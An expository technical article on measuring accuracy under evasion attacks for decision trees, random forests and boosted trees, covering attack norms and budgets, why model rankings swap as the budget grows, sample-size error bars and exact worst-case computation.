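# Accuracy under attack for tree-based classifiers, and how the attacker's budget changes which model ranks first

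## Tree-based classifiers, bounded attackers and the definition of accuracy under attack

A decision tree assigns an input to a class through a series of yes-or-no tests, each of which compares one feature of the input with a fixed number. Random forests and boosted trees combine many such trees, often hundreds. These models are a standard choice for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as records of card payments, loan applications, network connections or patients. Some people whose data is classified benefit from a wrong answer. For example, a fraudster who learns that large payments at night set off an alarm can split the payment or wait until morning.

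Accuracy under attack is the share of test examples that a classifier still gets right when an adversary may change each example in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. Unlike ordinary accuracy, which is a single number for each model, it has a value for every limit, so the ranking of two models can change as the limit grows.

### From one tree to many

Each internal node of a tree holds a feature and a threshold. An input whose value for that feature is at most the threshold goes left, any other input goes right, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. For example, the root of a small tree might test whether a loan applicant's age is at most 40, and the right-hand branch might then test whether income is at most 30,000. On a chart of age against income, the tree's three leaves correspond to three rectangles, which contain applicants up to 40, older applicants with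 incomes up to 30,000, and older applicants who earn more.

With more features, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes. Their sides stay straight because each test involves a single feature and so cuts at right angles to that feature's axis. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, compute the boxes by starting at the root with the whole space and cutting it in two at each node on the way down. The boxes fill the space without overlapping, so a tree is a partition of the input space with one output for each part, which is how *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) defines it.

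A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. Each split in a tree may also consider only a random subset of the features. In the textbook version, which Google's *Decision Forests* describes, every tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. Scikit-learn's *Ensembles* explains that this widely used Python library instead averages the trees' class probabilities. If three trees put the probability that a payment is fraudulent at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the vote is two to one against fraud, but the average is 0.6, so a forest that averages flags the payment. An attack that works on one kind of forest may therefore fail on the other, even when the trees are identical.

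Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The leaves hold real-valued scores instead of classes, and the model adds up the scores from all its trees. With two classes, the sign of the sum determines the prediction. XGBoost's tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, points out that forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained. A majority vote is also a sum, with leaves worth +1 or −1, so one definition of a successful attack works for both.

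An ensemble also divides the input space into boxes, but into far more of them than a single tree does. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) collects the thresholds from every tree in a forest, sorts them for each feature, and uses the resulting grid. All inputs within a grid cell reach the same leaf in any given tree, so the ensemble's output is constant there. A hundred distinct thresholds on each of two features give 101 × 101 = 10,201 cells, and each further feature with a hundred thresholds multiplies the total by 101.

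The standard attacks on neural networks compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most raises the model's error, and change the input that way. These attacks have no slope to follow in a tree ensemble, because its output is flat inside each box and jumps at the edge. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) still fooled boosted trees with attacks that don't need gradients, using changes to images that look like faint noise. They remark that the lack of a slope might lead people to think trees more robust than neural networks.

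Later work gets around the missing gradient in several ways. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses three methods that only query the model. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) smooths the trees so that they have a gradient. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to imitate the target model's probability outputs, attack that network, and then test the altered inputs on the target.

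Tree-based classifiers attract this attention partly because many people use them. Chen and colleagues cite a count in which 17 of 29 winning solutions in 2015 on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, used XGBoost. Newer neural models now compete on tabular data, but *Boundary on the Table* (2025) still names boosted trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost as the historical state of the art, and Nassiri and colleagues still use XGBoost as their conventional baseline.

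### What the attacker may do

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, distinguishes manipulation at training time, called poisoning, from manipulation at test time, called evasion. Poisoning damages the model itself by tampering with its training data. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs to a deployed model that was trained on clean data. The taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction and, according to the OECD's summary, also sorts attackers by their goals, access and knowledge. Accuracy under attack concerns only evasion, so a forest that scores well on it may still be easy to poison.

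An attacker who could change an input without limit could make almost any classifier fail, so measuring accuracy under attack requires a norm, which gives the size of a change, and a cap on that size. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses four norms and describes the kind of change each one encourages. The third column below gives the size, under each norm, of a sample change that raises the first of three features by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and leaves the third unchanged.

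| Norm | How it measures a change | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0) | Changes it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | few features, by limited amounts |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | small changes, less concentrated |
| L-infinity | largest single absolute change | 0.4 | small changes spread over many features |

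The cap is the budget, written ε. An attacker with norm p and budget ε can turn an input x into any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. With a budget of 0.45, an L-infinity attacker can make the sample change, but an L2 or L1 attacker cannot. The L-infinity size of a change never exceeds its L2 size, which never exceeds its L1 size, so at equal ε the L-infinity attacker can make every change the other two can, and usually more. An L0 budget is instead the number of features the attacker may change. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2020) defends against an attacker who can set up to b features to any value.

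The meaning of ε depends on how the features are scaled. Chen and colleagues first rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 is 30% of a feature's range. Nassiri and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation, so their largest budget, 0.5, is half a standard deviation. This can be a tiny part of the range if a feature has a few huge outliers. If every feature is either 0 or 1, any change has an L-infinity size of exactly 1, so an attacker can't change anything with a budget below 1 but can change every feature with a budget of 1.

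The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which also specifies which features the attacker can change, what he knows about the model and how many queries he may send. Chen and colleagues describe the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who know the model's structure and parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or only labels. In the study by Nassiri and colleagues, the attacker sees probabilities and may change every feature of a network connection, including to combinations that real traffic could not produce. They therefore present their results as a weakness of the model in feature space, not as proof that someone could generate the traffic.

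### The definition

Take a classifier f and n test examples, where example i has features xᵢ and true class yᵢ. Accuracy under attack at budget ε is

A(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε ]

The indicator, written as a 1 followed by a bracket, equals 1 when the condition in the bracket holds and 0 when it fails. An example counts toward A(ε) only if the classifier is right on the original and on every permitted variation. The attacker's knowledge and number of queries are not in the formula, but they matter when researchers estimate A(ε) by running attacks, since a poorly informed attacker may miss a change that would make the classifier wrong.

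In their 2020 paper, Calzavara and colleagues obtain the same quantity by subtraction. They remove from the test set the examples that the forest already misclassifies, then those that some permitted change would make it misclassify. Papers differ more in what they call this quantity than in how they define it. Calzavara and colleagues call it "robustness" in their 2023 paper, while *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) uses "astuteness".

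At ε = 0 the only permitted x′ is xᵢ itself, so A(0) is clean accuracy. A(ε) never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget permits every x′ that a smaller one does; an example that fails at 0.1 also fails at 0.2. Each example therefore has a minimum evasion distance, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong about it (zero if the classifier is already wrong). A(ε) is a step function that drops at each of these distances.

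A fraud detector with one feature and one threshold shows how accuracy under attack falls as the attacker's budget grows. The detector flags a payment when the feature exceeds 0.5. The test set has three honest payments, at 0.10, 0.42 and 0.60, and two fraudulent ones, at 0.55 and 0.80. The detector misclassifies only the honest payment at 0.60, so clean accuracy is 80%. With a budget of 0.06, an attacker can move the fraudulent payment at 0.55 down to 0.49, where it passes, but cannot change the other three correct answers, so accuracy under attack is 60%. With a budget of 0.20, the attacker can also push the honest payment at 0.42 over the threshold, which lowers accuracy to 40%. At 0.35, the fraudulent payment at 0.80 can also pass, leaving only the honest payment at 0.10 correctly classified, for an accuracy of 20%. Above 0.40, the attacker can push that payment over the threshold too,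 and accuracy is 0%.

A classifier that labels every payment honest ignores its input, so the attacker cannot affect it, and it scores 60% on the same test set at every budget. This majority-class baseline is less accurate than the threshold classifier at ε = 0 and more accurate from ε = 0.20 upwards. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that a constant model is the best possible one when the budget is too large, that the attacker makes no difference when the budget is too small, and that earlier comparisons of tree-training methods had picked their budgets arbitrarily.

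The formula also assumes that the correct class is still yᵢ, the class of the original input, after the features have changed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer to compare the prediction with the true class of the changed input. The two definitions agree if the permitted changes are too small to alter the true class. They may differ for an L0 attacker who can raise an applicant's income tenfold, since a person who really earned that much might deserve the loan. But nobody has labels for the changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, so in practice one has to use the original label.

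Like clean accuracy, A(ε) is an average over one sample of examples, but it can be more sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which the same tree, facing the same L1 attacker with a budget of 0.75, scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another whose points lie close to those of the first. The score drops because a few points in the second set are near enough to a threshold for the attacker to move them across it. The example is invented and two-dimensional, but it is a reason for some caution about a small gap between two models on one small test set.

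### Figures that share a name but not a meaning

Much of the literature defines robustness as keeping the prediction the same, whether or not it was right. Kantchelian and colleagues define evasion as finding the nearest input with a different prediction, and *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* likewise treats robustness as preserving the model's output. Under this definition, the share of examples whose prediction an attacker with budget ε cannot change, S(ε), is 100% at ε = 0 for every classifier, however inaccurate, and a constant classifier stays at 100% for every budget. An attacker also succeeds under this definition by changing a wrong prediction to the right one.

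*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy in this second way, as the share of samples on which no permitted change alters the prediction. It then defines an adversarial success rate, η = 1 − (adversarial accuracy ÷ clean accuracy). If the numerator counted only correct predictions, η would be the fraction of correct predictions that the attacker can spoil. But the numerator also counts wrong predictions that stay unchanged, so η does not reliably measure that fraction, as the fraud detector example shows.

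| Budget ε | Correct under every change, A(ε) | Unchanged under every change, S(ε) | η from A(ε) | η from S(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.06 | 60% | 80% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 20% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An attacker with no budget has a success rate of minus 25%, and one who spoils a quarter of the right answers has a success rate of zero. The whole discrepancy comes from the honest payment at 0.60, which the detector misclassifies. Its wrong answer stays the same until the budget reaches 0.10, and until then S(ε) counts that answer in the detector's favor.

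Gerlach and colleagues set their test budget at the ε where η reaches 0.1 for an ordinary random forest. For a forest with 80% clean accuracy, the target is 72% under either reading. The attacker has to spoil one correct prediction in ten under the correct-prediction reading, but has to change 28% of all predictions under the stability reading, which will generally take a larger budget. Their published figures probably follow the correct-prediction reading despite the written definition, because adversarial accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy for any method on any of their six datasets, and the two are equal for several robust models. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy if it counts only correct predictions, but it would tend to do so at small budgets if it counted every unchanged prediction.

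A reader who has only S(ε) and the clean accuracy A(0) can still bound A(ε). The classifier gets every example that S(ε) counts and A(ε) doesn't wrong, so these make up at most 1 − A(0) of all examples. Hence A(ε) lies between S(ε) + A(0) − 1 and the smaller of S(ε) and A(0). For the detector at ε = 0.06, the range is 60% to 80%, and the true value is 60%. The range is narrow for accurate models and nearly useless for inaccurate ones.

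Attack measures can also differ in their denominators. Nassiri and colleagues attack only the rows that the model first classified correctly, and their evasion rate is the share of those rows whose prediction changes. Accuracy under attack therefore equals exactly clean accuracy times one minus the evasion rate, provided that the test set and the attack are the same. Comparing evasion rates alone can reverse a ranking. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a 40% evasion rate classifies 57% of all examples correctly under attack, while a model with 70% clean accuracy and a lower evasion rate of 25% classifies 52.5% correctly. "Attack success rate" often means the same thing as evasion rate, but in the same paper's poisoning experiments it means the share of malicious rows carrying a planted trigger that the model classifies as benign.

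Security studies often report the detection rate, or recall, instead of overall accuracy. Recall is the share of malicious examples that the model catches. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports it under the name adversarial accuracy. Recall is a sound choice because attackers try to make malicious examples look legitimate, as when they disguise a fraudulent payment as an honest one, and not the reverse. But a model that flags every example has perfect recall, so recall is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate. Careful comparisons therefore set the same false-alarm rate for every model before measuring recall.

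If the attacker alters only malicious examples, and these make up a share m of the test set, then accuracy under attack is m × (detection rate under attack) + (1 − m) × (1 − false-alarm rate). For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an attack cuts the detection rate from 90% to 30%, the detector misses 60 more frauds, but accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

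## Why two models can swap places as the budget grows

Clean accuracy depends only on how many test examples a model gets right. Accuracy under attack also depends on how far each of those examples lies from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. If one model gets more examples right than another but its distances are shorter, it leads only while the budget is small.

### From minimum distances to a robustness curve

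Let rᵢ be the minimum evasion distance of test example i, with rᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. If rᵢ is at most ε, the smallest damaging change is within the attacker's reach and the example fails. If rᵢ is larger than ε, none of his permitted changes does any damage and the example counts as correct. The condition in the definition of A(ε) therefore holds exactly when rᵢ exceeds ε, which gives

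A(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ rᵢ > ε ]

Accuracy under attack at ε is the share of test examples whose minimum evasion distance is greater than ε.

In a tree, a value equal to a threshold goes left, so an input on the left must go past the threshold to change sides. A payment at 0.42 with a threshold of 0.5 stays correctly classified at a budget of exactly 0.08 but can be misclassified at any larger budget. There is therefore no smallest damaging change, and r is the limit, 0.08. The identity can be wrong only when the budget exactly equals such a distance.

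Once the distances are known, computing the whole curve takes little extra computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, recommends sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold across them. For tree ensembles, an exact solver can compute r, and attacks give upper bounds on it. For attacks that only work at a fixed budget, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, run a binary search on the budget for each example to estimate its distance.

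*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting this function of ε instead of a score at one budget. The paper plots the error, 1 − A(ε), so its robustness curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. It also defines a margin curve, which plots the share of predictions the attacker can change, 1 − S(ε), and so leaves out the models' ordinary mistakes.

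### Three models on ten examples

Suppose three models face the same ten test examples, six of which belong to the more common class. Model A gets nine right, with distances 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. Model B gets eight right, with distances 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.25. Model C is a baseline that always predicts the more common class, so it gets six right at every budget. The score for A or B at a given budget is the number of its distances above that budget.

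| Budget ε | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At a budget of 0.05, the attacker turns four of Model A's correct predictions into errors and none of Model B's. Model A is ahead of Model B only at budgets below 0.02. The two tie from 0.02 until 0.03, where Model B takes the lead. Model C passes Model A at 0.05 and Model B at 0.11. Someone who tested at only one budget would correctly pick Model A at 0.01, Model B at 0.05 or Model C at 0.15.

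Clean accuracy is the starting value of the curve A(ε). Since A(ε) never rises as the budget grows, clean accuracy is also its maximum, so Model C, at 0.6, could not have beaten Model B at a budget of 0.05 whatever its distances. Beyond setting this limit, clean accuracy does not determine how the models rank at larger budgets.

Göpfert and colleagues plot an example from earlier work that suggests one reason why the more accurate model would have the smaller distances. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a noisy reading of the label, drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. One classifier averages the weak features and predicts the sign of the average. The other uses only the strong feature, which a tree with a single split can do.

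With p = 0.9, η = 0.2 and d = 100, the average of the weak features has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. Without an attack, the averaging classifier is right 97.7% of the time and the one-split tree 90%. But an L-infinity attacker can shift all 100 weak features by ε at once, which moves their average by ε. The averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 84% at ε = 0.1, 50% at 0.2 and about 2% at 0.4. The one-split tree stays at 90% for every budget below 1, so it overtakes the averaging classifier at about ε = 0.07. The attacker exploits the same weak features that made the averaging classifier accurate. A large ensemble that uses many weak signals may be vulnerable in the same way, though how badly depends on where its thresholds fall.

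### Why a constant model wins in the end

Model C always predicts the same class, so its six right answers have infinite evasion distances. A two-class model that is not constant predicts each class somewhere in the input space, so an attacker who can change every feature can make it misclassify any test example with a finite change. Once the budget exceeds the largest change needed, that model scores zero, while the constant model still scores the majority-class share. The constant model usually overtakes it at a much smaller budget. Model B falls behind Model C at 0.11, although it doesn't reach zero until 0.25.

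The argument fails if the attacker can't change some features. A classifier that uses only those features is as immune as a constant one and may be more accurate, which makes it the better baseline. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends increasing the attacker's budget until accuracy reaches 0%, and treats an unbounded attack that doesn't get there as faulty. That is a good check for most models, but the accuracy of a constant model, or of a tree that splits only on features the attacker can't change, stays above 0% even under a sound attack.

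At some budget the constant model becomes unbeatable, and testing beyond it can no longer show that any model is worth using. One limit is easy to derive. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move any input to the point where all features equal 0.5. A classifier gives one answer at that point, so under attack it can be right about examples of only one class, and its score can't exceed the majority-class share. (For images, the guidelines observe, the same budget turns any picture into solid gray.)

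The useful range of budgets often ends much sooner, and *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* gives a way to find where. If two examples of different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to the same point, where the classifier must be wrong about one of them. Let m be the largest number of such pairs that can be chosen with no example in common. Each pair guarantees at least one error, so no classifier can have accuracy above 1 − m/n under attack on n examples.

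The fraud detector's test set has honest payments at 0.10, 0.42 and 0.60 and fraudulent ones at 0.55 and 0.80. From ε = 0.025, the attacker can move the payments at 0.55 and 0.60 to the same value, so the ceiling on accuracy under attack falls from 100% to 80%. From ε = 0.10, he can pair 0.42 with 0.55 and 0.60 with 0.80, and the ceiling falls to 60%, the accuracy of a baseline that labels every payment honest. The ceiling can't fall further, because each pair needs its own fraudulent payment and there are only two. At budgets of 0.10 or more, no model can beat the baseline on these five payments.

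Real datasets differ a lot in how quickly the ceiling falls as the budget grows. The same paper finds that at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the ceiling for the cylinder-bands dataset is unchanged, while for blood-transfusion no classifier can beat the majority-class baseline. The paper therefore picks three budgets for each dataset, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the ceiling's range.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, look instead at the smallest distance between two examples of different classes. In the L-infinity norm, this distance is 0.88 for a sample of handwritten digits and 0.07 for a sample of German traffic signs, so a budget of 0.3 may be reasonable for the digits but is far too large for the signs. They write that accuracy and robustness start to conflict when the budget reaches about this distance. The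 linking argument implies that the conflict starts at half the distance, 0.44 for the digits and 0.035 for the signs, because the attacker can move both examples.

A third approach is to set the budget according to what models can achieve. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests on cod-rna, a genomics dataset, with a budget of 0.025. This is smaller than the budget Chen and colleagues had used, and was chosen so that robust models could keep a test error close to that of ordinary ones. Even so, the accuracy of ordinary boosted trees falls from 96.6% to 62.4% under attack. That is worse than always predicting the most common class, which would get 66.7% because two thirds of the test examples belong to it. The paper's own robust trees get 78.7%, which shows that the budget is still worth testing.

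### What a single number keeps and loses

The area under the whole curve has a simple meaning. Each example adds 1/n to the height of the curve from budget zero up to its own distance, so it contributes rᵢ/n to the area. Summing over the examples,

∫₀^∞ A(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σᵢ rᵢ

The area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget is the mean minimum evasion distance, counting misclassified examples as zero. It is 0.07 for Model A, 0.12 for Model B and infinite for Model C.

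Papers on trees often report the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a model's prediction. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020), for instance, gives exact L-infinity averages for ordinary random forests over 100 test examples. They range from 0.332 on breast-cancer data down to 0.002 on web spam, so a budget that has little effect on the first forest can be fifty times what the second typically withstands.

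The mean reflects the overall scale of the distances but not their distribution, so it can't show whether the models swap places as the budget grows. The means 0.07 and 0.12, for example, don't show that Model A is better at small budgets. The mean also counts distances too large for any real attacker to cover. A natural remedy is to cap the distances at some largest budget E, replacing each rᵢ in the sum with the smaller of rᵢ and E, but the ranking then depends on E.

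| Area up to E | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| E = 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| E = 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| E = 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.113 | 0.120 |

Each model ranks first for some cut-off E. Dividing the area by E gives the average score against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to E, so choosing E means assuming something about attackers. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs justification, just as the choice of a single ε does.

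*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts either the mean or the median as the most useful single number when the attack has no budget limit. The median is roughly the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the examples. It is about 0.055 for Model A and 0.12 for Model B. A few very distant examples can inflate the mean but not the median.

There is some disagreement about whether the average should include misclassified examples. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that the area depends on clean accuracy, so it can't be compared fairly across models whose clean accuracy differs. The objection is sound for judging attacks, which is the paper's subject, but it seems weaker for choosing a model, since a wrong answer harms the user just as much when nobody attacked. Dividing the area by clean accuracy removes the dependence and gives the mean distance over correctly classified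 examples, which is 0.078 for Model A and 0.15 for Model B. But a model that classified only one easy example correctly, at a distance of 0.3, would score higher than both.

A large mean distance can also mean that a model is becoming close to a constant classifier, which predicts the same class for every input. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) trained a robust random forest on ijcnn1, a dataset with 90.5% of its test examples in one class. The mean distance rose from 0.028 for an ordinary forest to 0.111 for the robust one, but clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.3%, and the paper reports that the robust forest seldom predicts the rarer class.

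Models can also be compared by the largest budget at which each still meets the accuracy an application needs. At a requirement of 90%, only Model A qualifies, for budgets below 0.02. At 80%, Model A qualifies up to a budget of 0.03 and Model B up to 0.07. At 60%, Model C qualifies at any budget. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) bases its summary measure on such a requirement and finds the same kind of reversal among four neural networks that classify small photographs. The ordinary network ranks first when the requirement is above about 95%, and the network trained against small changes ranks first between 85% and 95%. As the requirement falls further, networks trained against increasingly large changes rank first.

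Sometimes none of these choices matters, because one model is at least as accurate as the other at every budget and therefore in any weighted average over budgets. This happens exactly when, with each model's distances sorted from smallest to largest, zeros included, that model's distance is at least as large as the other's in every position. If the accuracy curves cross, some weightings favor one model and some favor the other.

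Model B has the larger distance in eight of the ten positions, and both models have a zero in the lowest. Model A is ahead only in the second-lowest position, where it has 0.02 and Model B has 0, because Model B misclassifies one more example without any attack. That one example keeps Model B from being at least as good as Model A at every budget. In general, a model with lower clean accuracy than another can never be at least as good at every budget, because it is already behind at a budget of zero.

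### The case against testing at one budget

Researchers have often tested at only one budget. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five for several, and five for the full range.

In a toy example, two classifiers both separate the data perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and one with a squiggly boundary. When the attacker's budget is ε, the squiggly classifier makes no errors under attack and the smooth one misclassifies half the examples. At 2ε, the squiggly classifier misclassifies every example, while the smooth one still misclassifies only half.

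They also prove that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in one set and worse at every budget in the other. The proof needs only trees with one threshold on one feature. In a seven-point example, class 0 lies at 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95, and class 1 at 2.15, 2.15, 2.35 and 2.35. Without an attack, a tree that splits at 1 and a tree that splits at 2 both classify every point correctly. At small budgets, an attacker can push only class 0 points across the split at 1 and only class 1 points across the split at 2, so one can set the two accuracy curves independently. At budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the tree that splits at 1 gets 6, 6, 4 and 4 points right, and the tree that splits at 2 gets 7, 5, 5 and 3, so the lead changes at every step.

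A constructed example like this shows that a swap is possible, but not how common swaps are. To investigate that, Risse and colleagues measured published neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. The table gives their results, converted from error rates to accuracy, for an ordinary network and four trained with different robust methods.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margins for several norms |
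|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, ranks first among the four robust methods at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers commonly use for this dataset. At 8/255, two of the robust networks score below the 10% that a constant answer would get. These accuracies were measured by running attacks, so the true values may be lower.

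Training against a fixed budget can also distort the model. Suppose a method pushes most examples just over 0.10 from the decision boundary. Its accuracy will be excellent in a test at 0.10 but may fall sharply at 0.12. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found curves of accuracy against budget that change slope at roughly the training budget, which they treat as a possible sign of this kind of overfitting. Plotting the full curve makes the problem visible, though it doesn't prevent it.

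Larger comparisons also found that rankings depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and found that the relative robustness of two defenses could change with the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust image classifiers, all neural networks, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Twenty were CIFAR-10 models and ten were models for the larger ImageNet collection. As the L2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two ranks as the L-infinity budget varied. Some of this movement probably comes from models that are nearly tied, or from budgets at which most of them score close to zero. But models with very different scores at one budget can also swap places at another. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model scores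 70.3% and another 58.9%, yet their curves cross at a larger budget and the second model has slightly more area under its curve.

Scionis and colleagues respond by ranking models without choosing a single ε. For each image, they take the largest evasion distance that any model in the pool achieves, then draw the accuracy curve of an imaginary model that has these distances. A real model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. The weighting problem remains, because every budget counts equally up to the one where the imaginary model's accuracy reaches zero. The score also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a constant classifier would break it, since the imaginary model's accuracy would then never reach zero.

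Their attacks all follow gradients, so they would not work directly on trees. But the identity between distances and accuracy holds for any classifier, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* found crossings among boosted trees when it drew their curves from exact distances. The choice of norm can also change which of two models ranks higher, and a curve in one norm won't show this.

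### How many examples a comparison needs

Two models may swap places on a small test set only because of which examples happen to be in it. If a model's true score is p, its score on n independently drawn examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of such scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The margins below are 1.96 standard errors, in percentage points.

| True score | 100 examples | 300 examples | 1,000 examples |
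|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±5.7 | ±3.1 |
| 80% | ±7.8 | ±4.5 | ±2.5 |
| 90% | ±5.9 | ±3.4 | ±1.9 |

Studies of trees often use samples of 100 test points, because exact distances can take a long time to compute. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* used 100 test points for three of its four benchmark datasets and 5,000 for the fourth. Some full test sets are also small. The diabetes data in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* has 154 test records, so each one changes the error by 0.65 percentage points. In that paper, stumps (trees with a single split) trained on the exact robust loss have an error under attack of 31.8%, compared with 30.5% for an earlier method, a difference of two records.

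These margins apply to one budget chosen in advance. Searching the whole curve for a crossing gives many chances to find one by luck. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about sample distributions, gives a margin that holds at all budgets at once with 95% probability. This margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 examples and 7.8 for 300. The budget at which two curves cross is especially uncertain because the true difference there is zero.

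Comparing two models on the same examples removes much of the luck from the comparison. Some examples are hard for almost any model, such as a fraudulent payment that looks very much like an honest one, and if each model gets its own sample, one may draw more of these. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so it shrinks when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Both papers deal with tests of language models, but the formula is general.

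Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 examples right under attack and another gets 70. If they were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same examples and disagreed on only 14, with the first model right on 12 and the second on 2, the standard error falls to 3.6 points. Two equally good models would split those 14 at least this unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

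With distances for both models on the same examples, one can resample the examples with replacement, redraw both curves, and repeat this a few thousand times. A crossing that appears in nearly every redrawn pair is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. This procedure treats the two models as fixed, but retraining a random forest with a different random seed changes its thresholds and therefore its distances. A claim about training methods, rather than two particular forests, needs several trained models of each kind.

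## Computing the worst case exactly

Accuracy under attack at budget ε is the fraction of test examples that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. A successful attack proves that a damaging change exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. An exact method either finds a damaging change or proves that none exists. For a single tree, this takes one pass through the nodes. For an ensemble, the time can grow exponentially with the number of trees, although some large ensembles can be checked quickly.

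### A single tree

The loan tree described earlier splits applicants at age 40, then splits the older ones at an income of 30,000. Suppose it approves only the older applicants above the income threshold. Dividing age by 100 and income by 100,000 puts the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.3.

The tree correctly rejects an applicant with age 0.3 and income 0.1. Only one leaf accepts applicants, and its box covers ages above 0.4 and incomes above 0.3. Reaching that box requires raising age by 0.1 and income by 0.2. The distance is therefore 0.2 in L-infinity, 0.22 in L2, 0.3 in L1 and two features in L0.

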